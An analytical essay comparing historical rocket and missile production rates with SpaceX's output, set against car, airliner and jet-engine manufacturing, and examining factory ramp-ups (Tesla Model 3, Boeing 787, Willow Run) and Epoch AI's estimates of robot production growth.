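SpaceX's flights in 2025 needed about 367 new Merlins and Raptors, roughly the number of engines the Soviet Union had reached in 1980. Each of the five engines that lift an R-7 off the ground has roughly the thrust of a Merlin. Each also has four combustion chambers fed by one turbopump, so 64 rockets needed 1,280 cooled chambers, which are among the slowest parts of an engine to make. SpaceX's engines had a little under twice the total thrust, because a Raptor is much more powerful than a Merlin or an R-7 engine.

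The CIA warned that agreement between the two agencies did not mean high confidence in a figure. The R-7 estimates are probably among the more reliable, since other countries could track every launch. They also fit Encyclopedia Astronautica's count of more than 1,628 launches by 2000, an average of 38 a year. The agencies' estimates imply that the factory built about half of those rockets between 1975 and 1988.

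The Soviet Union needed so many rockets largely because its satellites didn't last. Many of its reconnaissance satellites took photographs on film and came back to Earth with it after a few weeks, and the agencies estimated that factories built 15 to 20 of the medium-resolution type alone in most years of the 1980s. Estimated production of R-7 rockets stayed close to 60 a year for a decade, even after a rocket exploded at the Plesetsk launch site in March 1980 and, according to Encyclopedia Astronautica's *Soyuz-U-PVB*, put the pad out of use for three years. By 1987 the estimate had dropped to between 45 and 49. Demand fell much further as satellites began to last for years and the Soviet state collapsed, and in recent years the R-7 family has flown about 20 times a year or less.

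### Minuteman

Minuteman is an American ICBM with three solid-fuel stages. The Defense Department approved its development in February 1958, and the first missiles went on alert in their silos in October 1962. Boeing, which led the work, says 1,000 were operational by April 1967.

That is an average of 18 or 19 missiles a month over four and a half years. Peak production must have been higher, because the average includes the slow start and the count leaves out missiles the Air Force fired in tests. Even at the average rate, the contractors made 222 first-stage motors a year, almost as many as the new Merlins SpaceX needed in 2025. Spaceline's *Minuteman I Fact Sheet* gives the first stage's thrust as 200,000 pounds, or 890 kilonewtons, slightly more than a Merlin's.

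Solid fuel made production much easier. Workers mix the propellant, pour it into the motor case around a removable core, and leave it to harden for several days. The motor has no pumps, and its chamber walls need no cooling channels. To raise output, a plant adds mixers and curing pits. A solid motor can fire only once, so the maker inspects every motor but test-fires only samples. This avoids the acceptance firing that can delay a liquid engine. Spaceline describes the finished missile as less expensive and much less labour-intensive than its liquid-fuelled counterparts.

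The work was also spread across several plants that could expand at the same time. In 1962, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *America's Strategic Ace in the Hole* listed Thiokol making first stages in Utah, Aerojet making second stages in California, Hercules making third stages in Utah, and Autonetics making guidance equipment near Los Angeles. Boeing assembled the missiles at Hill Air Force Base in Utah. The base's *Minuteman II and the beginning of Hill AFB's ICBM support* records nine missile assembly buildings, eleven warehouses and 40 storage igloos among the projects of 1960 and 1961. Guidance was probably the hardest part to make. Because the missile had to stay ready in its silo for years, Autonetics had to develop electronic components up to 100 times as reliable as any then available.

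The companies knew they had a buyer for the missile. According to the National Park Service, Boeing had nearly 12,000 people working on Minuteman by the beginning of 1960, a year before the missile's first full test flight. At the peak it had 39,700, or about 180 workers for each missile deployed per year. Many of them were installing and maintaining missiles in silos, so building the missiles took considerably fewer people.

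The Air Force stopped expanding the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles. Production continued until the late 1970s to replace older models with newer ones, and no new Minuteman has been built since. Air Force Global Strike Command still has 400 deployed.

### Scuds, large Soviet missiles and a current interceptor

The Scud-B, a short-range Soviet missile with one liquid-fuelled engine, resembled the V-2 in layout and was somewhat smaller. The CIA and DIA agreed that the Soviet Union built 1,000 a year from 1975 to 1977. The rate was down to 200 by 1982, and the CIA thought it fell to 125 in 1983.

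Soviet factories also built much larger missiles. The CIA estimated that they produced 89 SS-18s, which weigh about 210 tonnes when fuelled, and 85 of the smaller SS-19s in 1979. The DIA estimated 60 and 70. Including the R-7 family, these estimates give a total of 195 to 236 large liquid-fuelled rockets that year, each with at least two stages. For comparison, SpaceX built about 173 Falcon stages in 2025.

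In 2025 Lockheed Martin delivered about 600 PAC-3 MSE interceptors, which are missiles that shoot down aircraft and other missiles. In January 2026 the company and the US government agreed on a plan to raise the rate to 2,000 a year.

| Rocket | Peak rate | Mass of each | Time from start to peak | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-2 | 690 a month, January 1945 | About 3 tonnes, without propellant or warhead | 13 months from first assembly at the Mittelwerk | Production ended in April 1945 |
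| R-7 family | About 65 a year, late 1970s | About 24 tonnes, without propellant | About 20 years from first production in Samara | 45 to 49 in 1987; about 20 or fewer flights a year recently |
| Minuteman | More than 222 a year, 1960s | About 29 tonnes, with propellant | Probably under nine years from approval | Force held at 1,000; production ended in the late 1970s |
| Scud-B | 1,000 a year, 1975 to 1977 | About 2 tonnes, without propellant | More than ten years from entering service | 200 a year or fewer from 1982 |
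| PAC-3 MSE | About 600 a year, 2025 | About a third of a tonne, with propellant | About ten years so far | Still rising |

### How far demand explains the rates

The Scud is the clearest case of demand setting the production rate. Deliveries to Soviet forces fell from 800 a year in the mid-1970s to ten a year by 1984, and most of the factory's remaining output was exported. The factory had built 1,000 a year for at least three years, so lost know-how does not explain the drop. The CIA attributed the general decline in Soviet weapons output partly to newer weapons that could each do the work of more than one old one, so the armed forces ordered fewer. Minuteman deployment stopped when the Air Force had the number it wanted, much as satellite production lines go idle once a constellation is complete.

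American analysts once mistakenly assumed that the Soviet Union would build as many missiles as it could. In December 1957, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready two or at most three years after the first entered service (CIA 1957). The first, the R-7, entered service around the beginning of 1960, but a later estimate published by the State Department put the number of operational Soviet launchers in mid-1964 at only 205 to 235. The 1957 analysts may have been right about production capacity, since the Soviet Union built missiles at a far higher rate in the 1970s. It chose to build few R-7s as weapons and wait for better designs.

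The V-2 is the main evidence that a lack of orders did not always limit production. The Mittelwerk had a contract for 12,000 missiles and a target of 900 a month, and the government wanted as many as it could get, but output levelled off at 600 to 700 a month. Bombing disrupted the factory's suppliers, and many prisoners spent their days filing and refitting parts that arrived out of tolerance.

States could also buy missiles on a scale that commercial customers could not afford. Boeing was only one of the Minuteman contractors, and no satellite operator could have paid its 39,700 Minuteman workers out of subscriptions. The missile programmes show that factories could build large rockets by the hundred for a buyer who accepted the cost. If AI and robots lowered that cost, orders could rise a long way before production exceeded the rates that states reached in the 1970s.

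### How far the old rockets are comparable

The objection that missiles were cruder is strong for the V-2, which was unreliable and had to carry one tonne only about 300 kilometres. The Scud's task was also easier than any orbital rocket's. Production rates for both are poor guides to how fast a modern factory could build Falcon stages.

The objection is much weaker for the R-7, which put satellites and people into orbit. Encyclopedia Astronautica lists a 97.5 percent success rate for the R-7's production models. Minuteman's propulsion was simpler than Falcon 9's, but its guidance probably wasn't, given how reliable its electronics had to be.

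Engines have become harder to build, though. An R-7 engine had to work only once, while a Falcon booster's Merlins may fly up to 40 times. Raptor's combustion chamber runs at about five times the pressure of an R-7 engine's. Reuse offsets part of this difficulty by reducing the number of new engines needed. Falcon 9 needed 1.4 new engines per flight in 2025, while each R-7 used up six or seven.

The R-7 is therefore the best precedent for the level of output a country can sustain, but it is nearly useless for estimating growth. By either agency's figures, production stayed between 55 and 65 rockets a year from 1975 to 1985. A doubling time calculated from that decade would reflect how many satellites the Soviet Union wanted to launch and would give almost no information about how quickly the Samara factory could have expanded.

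## Space hardware compared with cars and airliners

The satellites launched in 2025 had a combined mass equal to ten minutes of the world's car production. Airbus alone delivered about 16 times that mass in airliners. If existing factories could make space hardware, a small part of their capacity could increase its output greatly. But a tonne of satellite takes far more work to make than a tonne of car, so comparing the industries by mass makes that growth look easier than it would be.

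### Items and tonnes

*Orbital Launches 2025*, a yearly count by the research firm BryceTech, lists 4,544 spacecraft with a total mass of 2,712 tonnes, or just under 600 kilograms each. McDowell's *Satellite statistics*, on Jonathan's Space Pages, lists almost the same number of satellites but a total of 3,194 tonnes. Different assumptions about the mass of Starlink satellites could explain the gap, which equals about 155 kilograms for each of the 3,100 launched that year. The higher total may count some of them at the mass of the original V2 Mini, which is about 225 kilograms heavier than the later version according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX launches largest batch of Starlink V2 Mini satellites to date* (2025). The comparisons below use the lower total, which is closer to the 2,600 tonnes that SpaceX gave investors.

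Vehicle makers built 96.4 million cars, trucks and buses in 2025, according to *Auto industry growth shifted east in 2025 amid global repositioning* from OICA, the industry's international association. At an assumed average of 1.5 tonnes each, they weighed 145 million tonnes.

Airbus (2026) delivered 793 airliners in 2025: 93 A220s, 607 from the A320 family, 36 A330s and 57 A350s. With rough empty weights of 36, 47, 125 and 145 tonnes, the total is

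93 × 36 + 607 × 47 + 36 × 125 + 57 × 145 ≈ 45,000 tonnes

This leaves out Boeing, the other large maker.

| Product | Items in 2025 | Tonnes each | Total tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, trucks and buses | 96.4 million | 1.5 | 145 million |
| Airbus airliners | 793 | 56 on average | 45,000 |
| LEAP jet engines | 1,802 | About 3 | 5,400 |
| Satellites and other spacecraft | 4,544 | 0.6 on average | 2,700 |
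| New Falcon stages | 173 | About 4 (upper), 25 (booster) | 860 |
| Starship upper stages | 5 | More than 100 | More than 500 |
| New Merlins and Raptors | About 367 | About 0.5 (Merlin), at most 2.9 (Raptor 2) | Under 500 |

### A jet engine and a fuselage

The closest counterpart to Raptor in the airliner industry is LEAP, the jet engine on every Boeing 737 MAX and many Airbus A320neos. CFM International, a joint venture of GE Aerospace and France's Safran, delivered 1,802 LEAPs in 2025, according to Air Data News' *GE Aerospace delivers 2386 commercial engines in 2025 despite supply chain constraints*. Starship's flights that year needed about 130 Raptors, so CFM delivered about 14 LEAPs for each Raptor needed.

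The Raptor 2 and the LEAP both need nickel-alloy castings, carefully balanced turbines and a test run before delivery. A Raptor 2 produces more than 15 times the thrust of a LEAP but runs for only minutes on each flight, while a LEAP has to run for thousands of hours between overhauls. The LEAP probably also contains many more precision parts, because its turbine has rows of separately made blades. CFM's output is good evidence that factories can build complicated turbine machinery by the thousand.

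A Falcon upper stage and an A320 fuselage are both mainly aluminium tubes about four metres across. The 607 A320-family aircraft had an average length of 41 metres, which gives 25 kilometres of fuselage. SpaceX's 165 upper stages and eight boosters came to about 2.5 kilometres, a tenth as much. The fuselage needs doors, windows, floors and extensive wiring, and its joints have to survive tens of thousands of flights. The Falcon stage has to hold liquid oxygen without leaking, but an upper stage only has to do this once.

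### Revenue per kilogram

Revenue is harder to compare because SpaceX sells launches and internet subscriptions, not stages and satellites. Totals for the whole space economy don't help much either, because they cover much more than rockets and satellites. The Journal of Space Commerce's *Record Launches and Broadband Growth Propel Global Space Economy to $429 Billion* reports that $165 billion of the 2025 total came from ground equipment, including satellite navigation receivers, and $105 billion from satellite services.

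SpaceX's spending is a better guide. The segment that runs Starlink had capital expenditure of $4.18 billion in 2025. If SpaceX books its satellites there, as seems likely, that is an upper limit on what they cost, because it also covers ground stations and factory expansion. The 3,100 satellites launched that year weighed about 1,780 tonnes, at 575 kilograms each:

$4.18 billion / 1,780 tonnes = $2.3 million per tonne, or $2,300 per kilogram

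Airbus earned €52.6 billion from commercial aircraft in 2025, according to CAPA's *Airbus reports 793 commercial deliveries, 1000 gross commercial aircraft orders in 2025* (2026). At that year's average exchange rate, that is about $59 billion, or $1,300 per kilogram of aircraft delivered, including services and profit. A car sold by the factory for $25,000, a guess at the world average, earns $17 per kilogram. A Starlink satellite therefore costs at most about twice as much per kilogram as an airliner, but perhaps 100 times as much as a car.

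### Labour hours per tonne

None of these industries publishes labour hours per tonne, but staff numbers allow rough estimates if each person works 1,800 hours a year. Toyota has about 380,000 employees and built 11.2 million vehicles in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Toyota Keeps Title as Top Carmaker With Record Sales in 2025* (2026):

380,000 × 1,800 / (11.2 million × 1.5 tonnes) = 41 hours per tonne

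Airbus has roughly 100,000 people in its commercial aircraft business, which works out to 4,000 working hours per tonne. The same method gives only a very loose upper limit for satellites, because many of SpaceX's 22,000 employees build rockets, make customers' terminals or run data centres. Dividing the whole workforce's hours by the 2,090 tonnes Redmond builds a year gives 19,000 hours per tonne.

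Final assembly plants offer a narrower comparison. Denain and Rivière give figures from which a plant the size of Tesla's in Texas would need 4,000 to 6,000 workers. At their typical 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year, its 5.5 million square feet would produce 550,000 cars. Each car would take 13 to 20 hours, or 9 to 13 hours per tonne. For Amazon's Kirkland plant, with the 200 planned jobs and the claimed 27 satellites a week at 0.6 tonnes each, the estimate is

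200 × 1,800 / (27 × 52 × 0.6) = 430 hours per tonne

At Kirkland's average of 12 a week since April 2025, the estimate rises to 960. If Amazon has hired more than 200 people, both estimates are too low.

| Product | Hours per tonne, final plant | Hours per tonne, whole company | Dollars per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 9 to 13 | 41 (Toyota) | 17 |
| Airliners | Not published | 4,000 (Airbus) | 1,300 |
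| Satellites | 430 to 960 (Amazon) | Far below 19,000 (SpaceX) | At most 2,300 (SpaceX) |

The estimates leave out suppliers' workers. This makes cars and airliners look less labour-intensive than they are, because the manufacturers buy most of the parts. SpaceX has not published enough data for a similar estimate of engines or stages.

### Why a kilogram of satellite costs more

Carmakers often say that a car has about 30,000 parts, or 20,000 per tonne. The figure commonly quoted for an A320 is 340,000, or only about 7,000 per tonne, so the number of parts does not explain the gap between cars and airliners.

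Production volume probably matters most. The 550,000-car plant would finish a car every minute, while Redmond finishes a satellite every 2.4 hours. A $10 million robotic work cell would add about $3 to the cost of each car on a line that builds three million before the model changes. On a line that builds 11,000 satellites, three years' output at Redmond, it would add about $900 to each, and people with hand tools may be cheaper.

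Frequent design changes make automation harder to justify because a company has less time to recover the cost of each machine. SpaceX is on its third main Starlink model since 2019. The A320 family has kept much the same fuselage since the 1980s, but Airbus builds too few aircraft to automate as carmakers do.

Tolerances and testing add more hours. A one-millimetre gap between car body panels may annoy the buyer, but a much smaller error in a turbopump can destroy the engine. A new car spends minutes on test rollers, whereas Amazon's satellites spend days in testing. For airliners, regulators must also approve the design and the production system, and the maker has to keep records of critical parts, so changing a supplier or a process takes time. Satellites need no equivalent certificate, so their owners can decide how much testing to pay for. This may be one reason Starlinks cost so much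 less per kilogram than traditional satellites.

### Ten and a hundred times today's output

Dividing satellite tonnage by the mass of the year's vehicles or Airbus airliners gives the following shares.

| Satellite output | Tonnes a year | Share of vehicle mass | Compared with Airbus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2,712 | 0.0019 percent | 6 percent |
| Ten times | 27,120 | 0.019 percent | 61 percent |
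| A hundred times | 271,200 | 0.19 percent | 6.1 times |

SpaceX's long-term goal is to launch a million tonnes a year, which is 0.7 percent of the mass of the vehicles built in 2025. China built 3.25 million more vehicles in 2025 than in 2024, an increase of almost five million tonnes.

The shares are much larger when measured by labour or cost. At 430 to 960 hours per tonne, a hundredfold increase in satellite production would need 65,000 to 145,000 people in final assembly. Assembling the world's vehicles, at 13 to 20 hours each, takes 700,000 to 1.05 million. The satellites would therefore need 6 to 21 percent as many workers as car assembly, compared with a share of 0.19 percent by mass. At $2,300 per kilogram, they would cost about $620 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the car industry's estimated $2.4 trillion in revenue. These estimates are pessimistic because labour and cost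 per tonne would fall as volume rose, but they are still a better guide than mass to how much of the car industry such an expansion would absorb.

### What existing plants could contribute

| | Could transfer | Could not, or not easily |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Machine tools, robot arms, circuit-board lines, metal printers, cranes | Car paint shops and body presses |
| Skills | Planning a line, machining, wiring, welding, inspection | Handling liquid oxygen, aligning lasers, tuning phased-array antennas |
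| Suppliers | Makers of motors, batteries, power electronics, wiring, castings and forgings | No ready substitute for makers of space solar arrays, laser terminals and heat shield tiles |

A converted plant would also need equipment that carmakers don't use, such as vacuum chambers for satellites and test stands for rocket engines. Aircraft plants are a better match for rocket stages because they already work with large, light structures and inspect them for hidden flaws. Car plants are far more numerous and better suited to satellite electronics and final assembly.

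Many car plants also have spare capacity. The European Union and the United Kingdom built 14.2 million vehicles in 2025, down from 17.7 million in 2019, according to OICA's *World Motor Vehicle Production by Country/Region and Type* (2026). The 3.5 million vehicles in that gap would weigh 5.2 million tonnes, 19 times the mass of annual satellite output after a hundredfold increase. North American light vehicle output is 10 percent below its earlier peak (Opportimes, 2026). Carmakers have closed some plants since those peaks, so not all the lost output is idle capacity.

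The space industry is so small that converting one or two plants could change its output. Denain and Rivière cite Ford's three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, which took eight to ten months to convert from petrol to electric vehicles. Amazon's Kirkland satellite plant covers about 172,000 square feet. A plant the size of Louisville with Kirkland's claimed output per square foot would build about 24,500 satellites a year, with a total mass of 14,700 tonnes, more than five times that of all the satellites launched in 2025. At Kirkland's average output since April 2025, the total would still be more than double the mass launched in 2025.

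American carmakers made much larger changes in the Second World War, when they switched to military vehicles. Ford in Louisville was replacing one car with another and could keep many of its suppliers, but a satellite maker that took over the building would still have to find suppliers of solar arrays, lasers and antennas for 24,500 satellites.

### Why airliner makers have struggled to grow

Airliner makers have had buyers, money and working factories for years, yet their output has risen slowly. Airbus ended 2025 with a record backlog of 8,754 aircraft, or 11 years of work at the 2025 rate, according to Travel Weekly's *Airbus projects almost 100 extra aircraft deliveries this year*. Its deliveries rose from 735 in 2023 to 793 in 2025, a pace that would double output in 18 years. The 2025 total was below both Airbus's original target of about 820 and the 863 aircraft it delivered in 2019.

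Engine shortages have been a large part of the problem. Airlines that buy an A320neo choose either a LEAP or an engine from Pratt & Whitney, which would not commit to supplying as many as Airbus had ordered. Air Data News' *Airbus targets around 870 deliveries in 2026* reported that Airbus had scaled back its planned increase as a result. Airbus now expects to build 70 to 75 A320-family aircraft a month by the end of 2027, compared with the 51 a month it delivered in 2025. LEAP deliveries rose by 28 percent in CFM's record year, but this did not make up for the shortage, and A320-family deliveries rose only from 602 to 607.

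CFM delivered 1,407 LEAP engines in 2024 and 1,802 in 2025, which implies a doubling time of 2.8 years. But it had delivered 1,570 in 2023, so much of the increase was a recovery, and the doubling time from 2023 to 2025 is ten years. Quartr's *Safran (SAF) Q4 2025 earnings summary* gives a target of 2,600 engines by 2028, which would mean doubling every 5.7 years.

GE Aerospace's *Annual report* describes a team that found four constraints in one production process and raised its average output tenfold, to more than 470 pieces a week, but the company's total engine deliveries rose by 26 percent that year. AI that found such fixes in every process at once might raise total deliveries much more, but only where the constraint is how people organise the work and not a lack of furnaces or forges.

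Raptor production could run into the same limits, because SpaceX competes with jet engine makers for castings and forgings. CFM's target alone adds about 800 engines a year, which together weigh 2,400 tonnes, more than a thousand Raptor 3s.

Satellite makers have more freedom than Airbus because they can redesign a part or change suppliers without recertifying an aircraft. Airbus also has reason to expand cautiously, since new plants would be a burden if orders fell and airlines unhappy with the wait have few other manufacturers to turn to. A satellite maker in a boom might not share these concerns. Converted plants could therefore probably multiply satellite assembly well before foundries could supply enough engines to launch the satellites, unless SpaceX learned to reuse Starship many times.

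## How fast factories reach their planned rate

A new or converted factory rarely produces much when it opens. Tesla planned to build more than 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, but it did not average that many over a full quarter until the spring of 2019. Boeing delivered its first 787 more than three years late. A forecast that assumes full capacity from opening day will therefore be well above the factory's actual output.

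### From empty site to steady rate

The ramp is the period between a factory's first unit and its planned steady rate. It starts after builders have put up the shell and connected power, water and ventilation, and engineers have installed and tested each machine. Workers usually build the first units slowly and partly by hand. Amazon, for example, needed six months for its first 27 satellites. As the workers speed up, they find parts that don't fit, software that fails and suppliers who can't keep pace. SpaceX's Raptor crisis of 2021 came at this stage. Output levels off once engineers have fixed the faults that stop the line most often.

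Output during a ramp usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then hardly at all. For example, in a line of 50 stations with no spare stock between them, one stopped station stops them all. If the stations fail independently and each works 90 percent of the time, the line runs 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent, of the time. It runs 8 percent of the time if each station works 95 percent of the time, 61 percent at 99 percent, and 95 percent at 99.9 percent. Improving the stations further can add little output.

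A common formula for such a curve is the logistic:

r(t) = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − t₀)))

where r is the production rate, K is the planned rate, g is the growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the time when the factory reaches half of K. Early on, output doubles every ln 2 / g. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the planned rate takes ln 81 / g, or about 6.3 of those early doubling times. A factory whose output at first doubles every month and a half would need nine and a half months.

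### Tesla's Model 3

In February 2017 Tesla told shareholders that Model 3 production would start in July, exceed 5,000 a week in the fourth quarter and reach 10,000 a week in 2018, according to Green Car Reports (2017). Musk predicted more than 1,600 cars by September, but Tesla had built 260, according to *Tesla Model 3 Production Is 84% Lower Than What Elon Musk Promised* (Korosec, 2017).

| Quarter | Model 3s built | Average per week | Doubling time since previous quarter |
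|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2017 | 260 | 20 | |
| October to December 2017 | 2,425 | 190 | 0.9 months |
| January to March 2018 | 9,766 | 750 | 1.5 months |
| April to June 2018 | About 28,600 | 2,200 | 1.9 months |
| July to September 2018 | About 53,200 | 4,100 | 3.3 months |
| October to December 2018 | About 61,400 | 4,700 | 15 months |
| January to March 2019 | About 63,000 | 4,800 | About 7 years |
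| April to June 2019 | About 72,500 | 5,600 | 15 months |

Tesla's average production rates follow an S-curve. Tesla took roughly nine months to go from 10 to 90 percent of 5,000 cars a week, close to what the formula gives with the doubling time from early 2018. With the doubling time from late 2017, the formula gives six months, so it is a poor forecasting tool while a ramp is still under way.

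The first serious bottleneck was the line that packed battery cells into modules. Tesla (2017) told shareholders in November that its own engineers had to take over and redesign key parts that suppliers had built for two of the line's four zones. In short bursts, the lines for seats, paint, stamping and drive units had exceeded 1,000 cars' worth a week, while body welding, battery packs and final assembly had reached about 500. The whole factory averaged 190 cars a week that quarter. Tesla moved its target of 5,000 a week to late March 2018.

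In January, Tesla moved the target again, to the end of June, and aimed to build 2,500 cars a week by the end of March (DW, *Tesla's Model 3 slowed down*). In its next shareholder letter, Tesla (2018) kept both dates but warned that it had found weekly rates hard to predict. It built 2,020 cars in the last week of March. The Truth About Cars' *Hitting the Ramp* (2018) calculated that the weekly rate had been in the mid-600s over the previous 12 weeks, and reported that Tesla had borrowed workers from its other models for the final push.

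By May Tesla had largely fixed the module line, partly by removing some of its automation. Tesla (2018) admitted to "adding too much automation too quickly" and said it had gone back to manual or semi-automated work on parts of the module line, on part of the system that moved materials, and on two steps of general assembly. Welding and most other processes stayed automated. Tesla also stopped production for days at a time so engineers could work on the known faults together.

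General assembly, where workers add components to the painted body, was the next problem. Tesla had designed its main assembly line, GA3, around hundreds of robotic lifters that brought parts to the cars, and the lifters broke down too often. If 200 lifters each worked 99 percent of the time and any failure stopped the line, the line would run only 13 percent of the time. Tesla built a second line, GA4, in a large tent beside the factory and laid it out like its older lines for other models. Tesla (2018) reported that quality and cost were about the same on both lines. General assembly made up only about 3 percent of the car's cost, excluding components, so the lifters could not have saved much money.

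Tesla narrowly missed the end-of-June deadline, according to Fortune (2018), and built about 5,000 cars a week in several weeks of July. It averaged 4,100 a week over the July–September quarter, so the announced rate was again one the line reached only in its best weeks.

### Boeing's 787

Boeing planned to deliver the first 787 in May 2008 but delivered it in September 2011. Suppliers in several countries were to design and build whole sections, with wiring and pipes installed, so that Boeing's workers near Seattle could join them in as little as three days. But the first sections arrived unfinished, and fasteners were so scarce that workers held parts of the first aircraft together with temporary ones.

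Boeing had to finish suppliers' work on its own 787 line. Manufacturers call this travelled work. It is expensive because the final assemblers lack the suppliers' tools and experience, and may have to remove finished parts to reach unfinished ones. It also takes up factory space. If each aircraft takes 33 days instead of the planned three, a plant needs room for 11 aircraft instead of one to keep finishing one every three days. In 2009 Boeing bought the South Carolina plant of Vought, a struggling supplier, to get control of its work. Dozens of early 787s needed repairs or changes after leaving the line.

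| Date | 787s a month | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | Peak |
| October 2021 | 2 | Inspections and repairs; deliveries halted |
| Autumn 2024 | 4 | Five planned by the end of the year |
| October 2025 | 7 | Stabilising |
| October 2026 | 8 | Move to ten due to start by the end of the year |

The peak figure comes from Forecast International (2025), which blames the later cuts on the pandemic and quality problems. AviTrader (2021) reported the rate of two a month while Boeing was still discussing with regulators what it had to do to resume deliveries. Output then doubled twice in about four years, in factories that had already built 13 a month. Recovering an old rate was therefore not much faster than Redmond's growth in satellite mass.

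Late engines pushed 787 production below eight a month in early 2026, according to Holve's *787 Instability Threatens Program’s Ramp-Up Timeline and Boeing’s Broader Commercial Aircraft Deliveries* (2026). Engine supply then improved, but late business-class seats began to delay deliveries of finished aircraft. Boeing delivered 22 in the third quarter, just over seven a month, according to 金融界's *波音(BA.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese summary of its October earnings call. Engines are still the main obstacle to reaching ten a month. A second assembly building in South Carolina will add a third line, but most of the new capacity will not be available until the second half of 2027.

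Even a small increase can go wrong on a mature product. Boeing planned to raise 737 production from 42 to 47 a month, or 12 percent, by the summer of 2026. *Boeing share price plummets with slower 737 production* (Catchpole and Tiwary, 2026) reported that the increase had slipped to early 2027 and that Boeing could not make wings fast enough. On the October call, chief executive Kelly Ortberg said some of the changes meant to support the higher rate had not worked as expected.

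### Willow Run and Tesla Shanghai

Ford began building its Willow Run plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941 and promised one B-24 bomber an hour, but it finished only 56 in 1942. Ford had tooled the plant as it would for a car, with hard steel dies that were slow to alter, while the army kept changing the bomber's design. Housing near the rural site was so scarce that many workers left.

Managers moved much of the parts work to other plants. The army began making many of its changes at separate centres after the bombers left the line, so the plant could build one design for longer. In 1944 the plant passed 400 bombers a month, counting kits that other companies assembled, which was close to the promised rate. If it built most of its 56 bombers of 1942 in the last four months of that year, output doubled about every four months until the spring of 1944. An empty B-24 weighed about 16.5 tonnes,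 so 400 a month comes to 79,000 tonnes a year, about 1.8 times the mass of the aircraft Airbus delivered in 2025.

Tesla's Shanghai plant was much faster. When Tesla announced the plant in July 2018, it expected the first cars in about three years. Construction started in January 2019, and the plant was building trial cars eight months later. By the end of the year, Tesla said it could build 3,000 cars a week there, though this figure was capacity rather than output, and the cars still used some imported battery packs.

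Tesla's Shanghai factory had the advantage of making a car Tesla already knew how to build, and its engineers knew which automation didn't work. Willow Run's managers had to learn to make a new product in a new building with mostly new workers, while their customer changed the design. A satellite maker that introduces a new model with each new factory will have a ramp more like Willow Run's.

### Wartime growth and the Epoch AI estimates

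Single factories show how long a ramp takes, but not how fast a whole industry can grow when demand jumps. Denain and Rivière tried to estimate this for robots in their Epoch AI report. They compared annual growth multipliers before and after past demand shocks, then checked the result against their estimates for factories and components. They assumed money was practically unlimited and ordinary people managed and staffed the factories.

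The table adds the ratio of the two multipliers and the doubling time that the later one implies.

| Case | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Ratio | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 | 13 months |
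| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65-fold | 4.7 | 5 months |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7-fold | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude from the most comparable cases that a demand shock multiplies annual growth by 1.4 to 2.2. Planes, tanks and shells fall within that range, but rubber and drones do not. The drone figure is low, possibly because it covers world production rather than just Ukraine, where they describe workshops growing into an industry that made over two million drones a year. The report's notes add less comparable cases, including satellites, weight-loss drugs and products suddenly in demand during the Covid pandemic.

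Applying the range to robots gives doubling times of five to eight months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for older products such as robotic arms. It is doubtful that the ratio carries over from one industry to another. Rubber output was barely growing before the war, so its ratio was huge, while American tank output was already growing 2.57-fold a year and could hardly have sped up as much. The doubling times after the shock may be a better guide. They ranged from five to 13 months in the four wartime cases from the 1940s, and governments achieved them by redirecting whole industries.

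For humanoids, Denain and Rivière imagine a shock at the end of 2027, when makers are building 200,000 a year and doubling output every nine months (about 2.5-fold growth a year). Multiplying that growth by 1.4 and 2.2 gives 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year. Three years at those rates would bring output to between 9 and 34 million a year by the end of 2030, which they round to 10 to 30 million.

Their estimate based on factories and parts is lower. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Most of the difference arises because makers would spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of fast growth instead of three. Two years at the same growth rates would give 2.5 to 6 million, so the methods agree fairly well once construction time is included.

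Staffing the factories should be easier than building them. Construction takes at least six months in China and usually two years or more in the West. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build them and then 40,000 to 120,000 operators to run them. Companies could train the operators during construction.

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots, and they do not model superintelligent AI directing the expansion. They expect robots to eventually speed up construction, component production and their own improvement, but only after companies have deployed many capable ones. Their figures therefore describe how the first few waves of factories might go under human management, and do not set a limit on later growth.

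### Which delays AI could shorten

Most of the Model 3 and 787 delays came from failures of engineering and coordination. Tesla already had a working car factory, so it lost time mainly to machines that didn't work as their designers expected. Boeing lost years to sections that suppliers shipped unfinished and to parts that nobody had ordered in time. AI could plausibly have prevented much of this delay by simulating the production line in detail, rewriting robot software overnight and tracking every part at every supplier.

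Construction, curing, shipping and testing are less flexible, though there is some room in each.

| Delay | What sets the time | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Concrete work, steel, access for cranes and crews | Better sequencing; robots working through the night |
| Curing | Chemistry: hours for carbon-fibre parts, about four weeks for concrete to reach its rated strength | Faster-setting materials; more moulds, which raise output but do not speed up each part |
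| Shipping | Several weeks by sea for heavy machines | Earlier orders; air freight; making machines nearby |
| Testing | How long the hardware has to run, shake or stay cold | More tests in parallel; fewer repeats after mistakes |

Western construction times are probably well above the physical minimum, because the best Chinese projects take less than half as long under the same physical limits, such as the time concrete needs to set. Much of the gap must come from permits, labour and organisation. AI could help builders plan the work and prepare permit applications, but governments would still decide how quickly to approve them.

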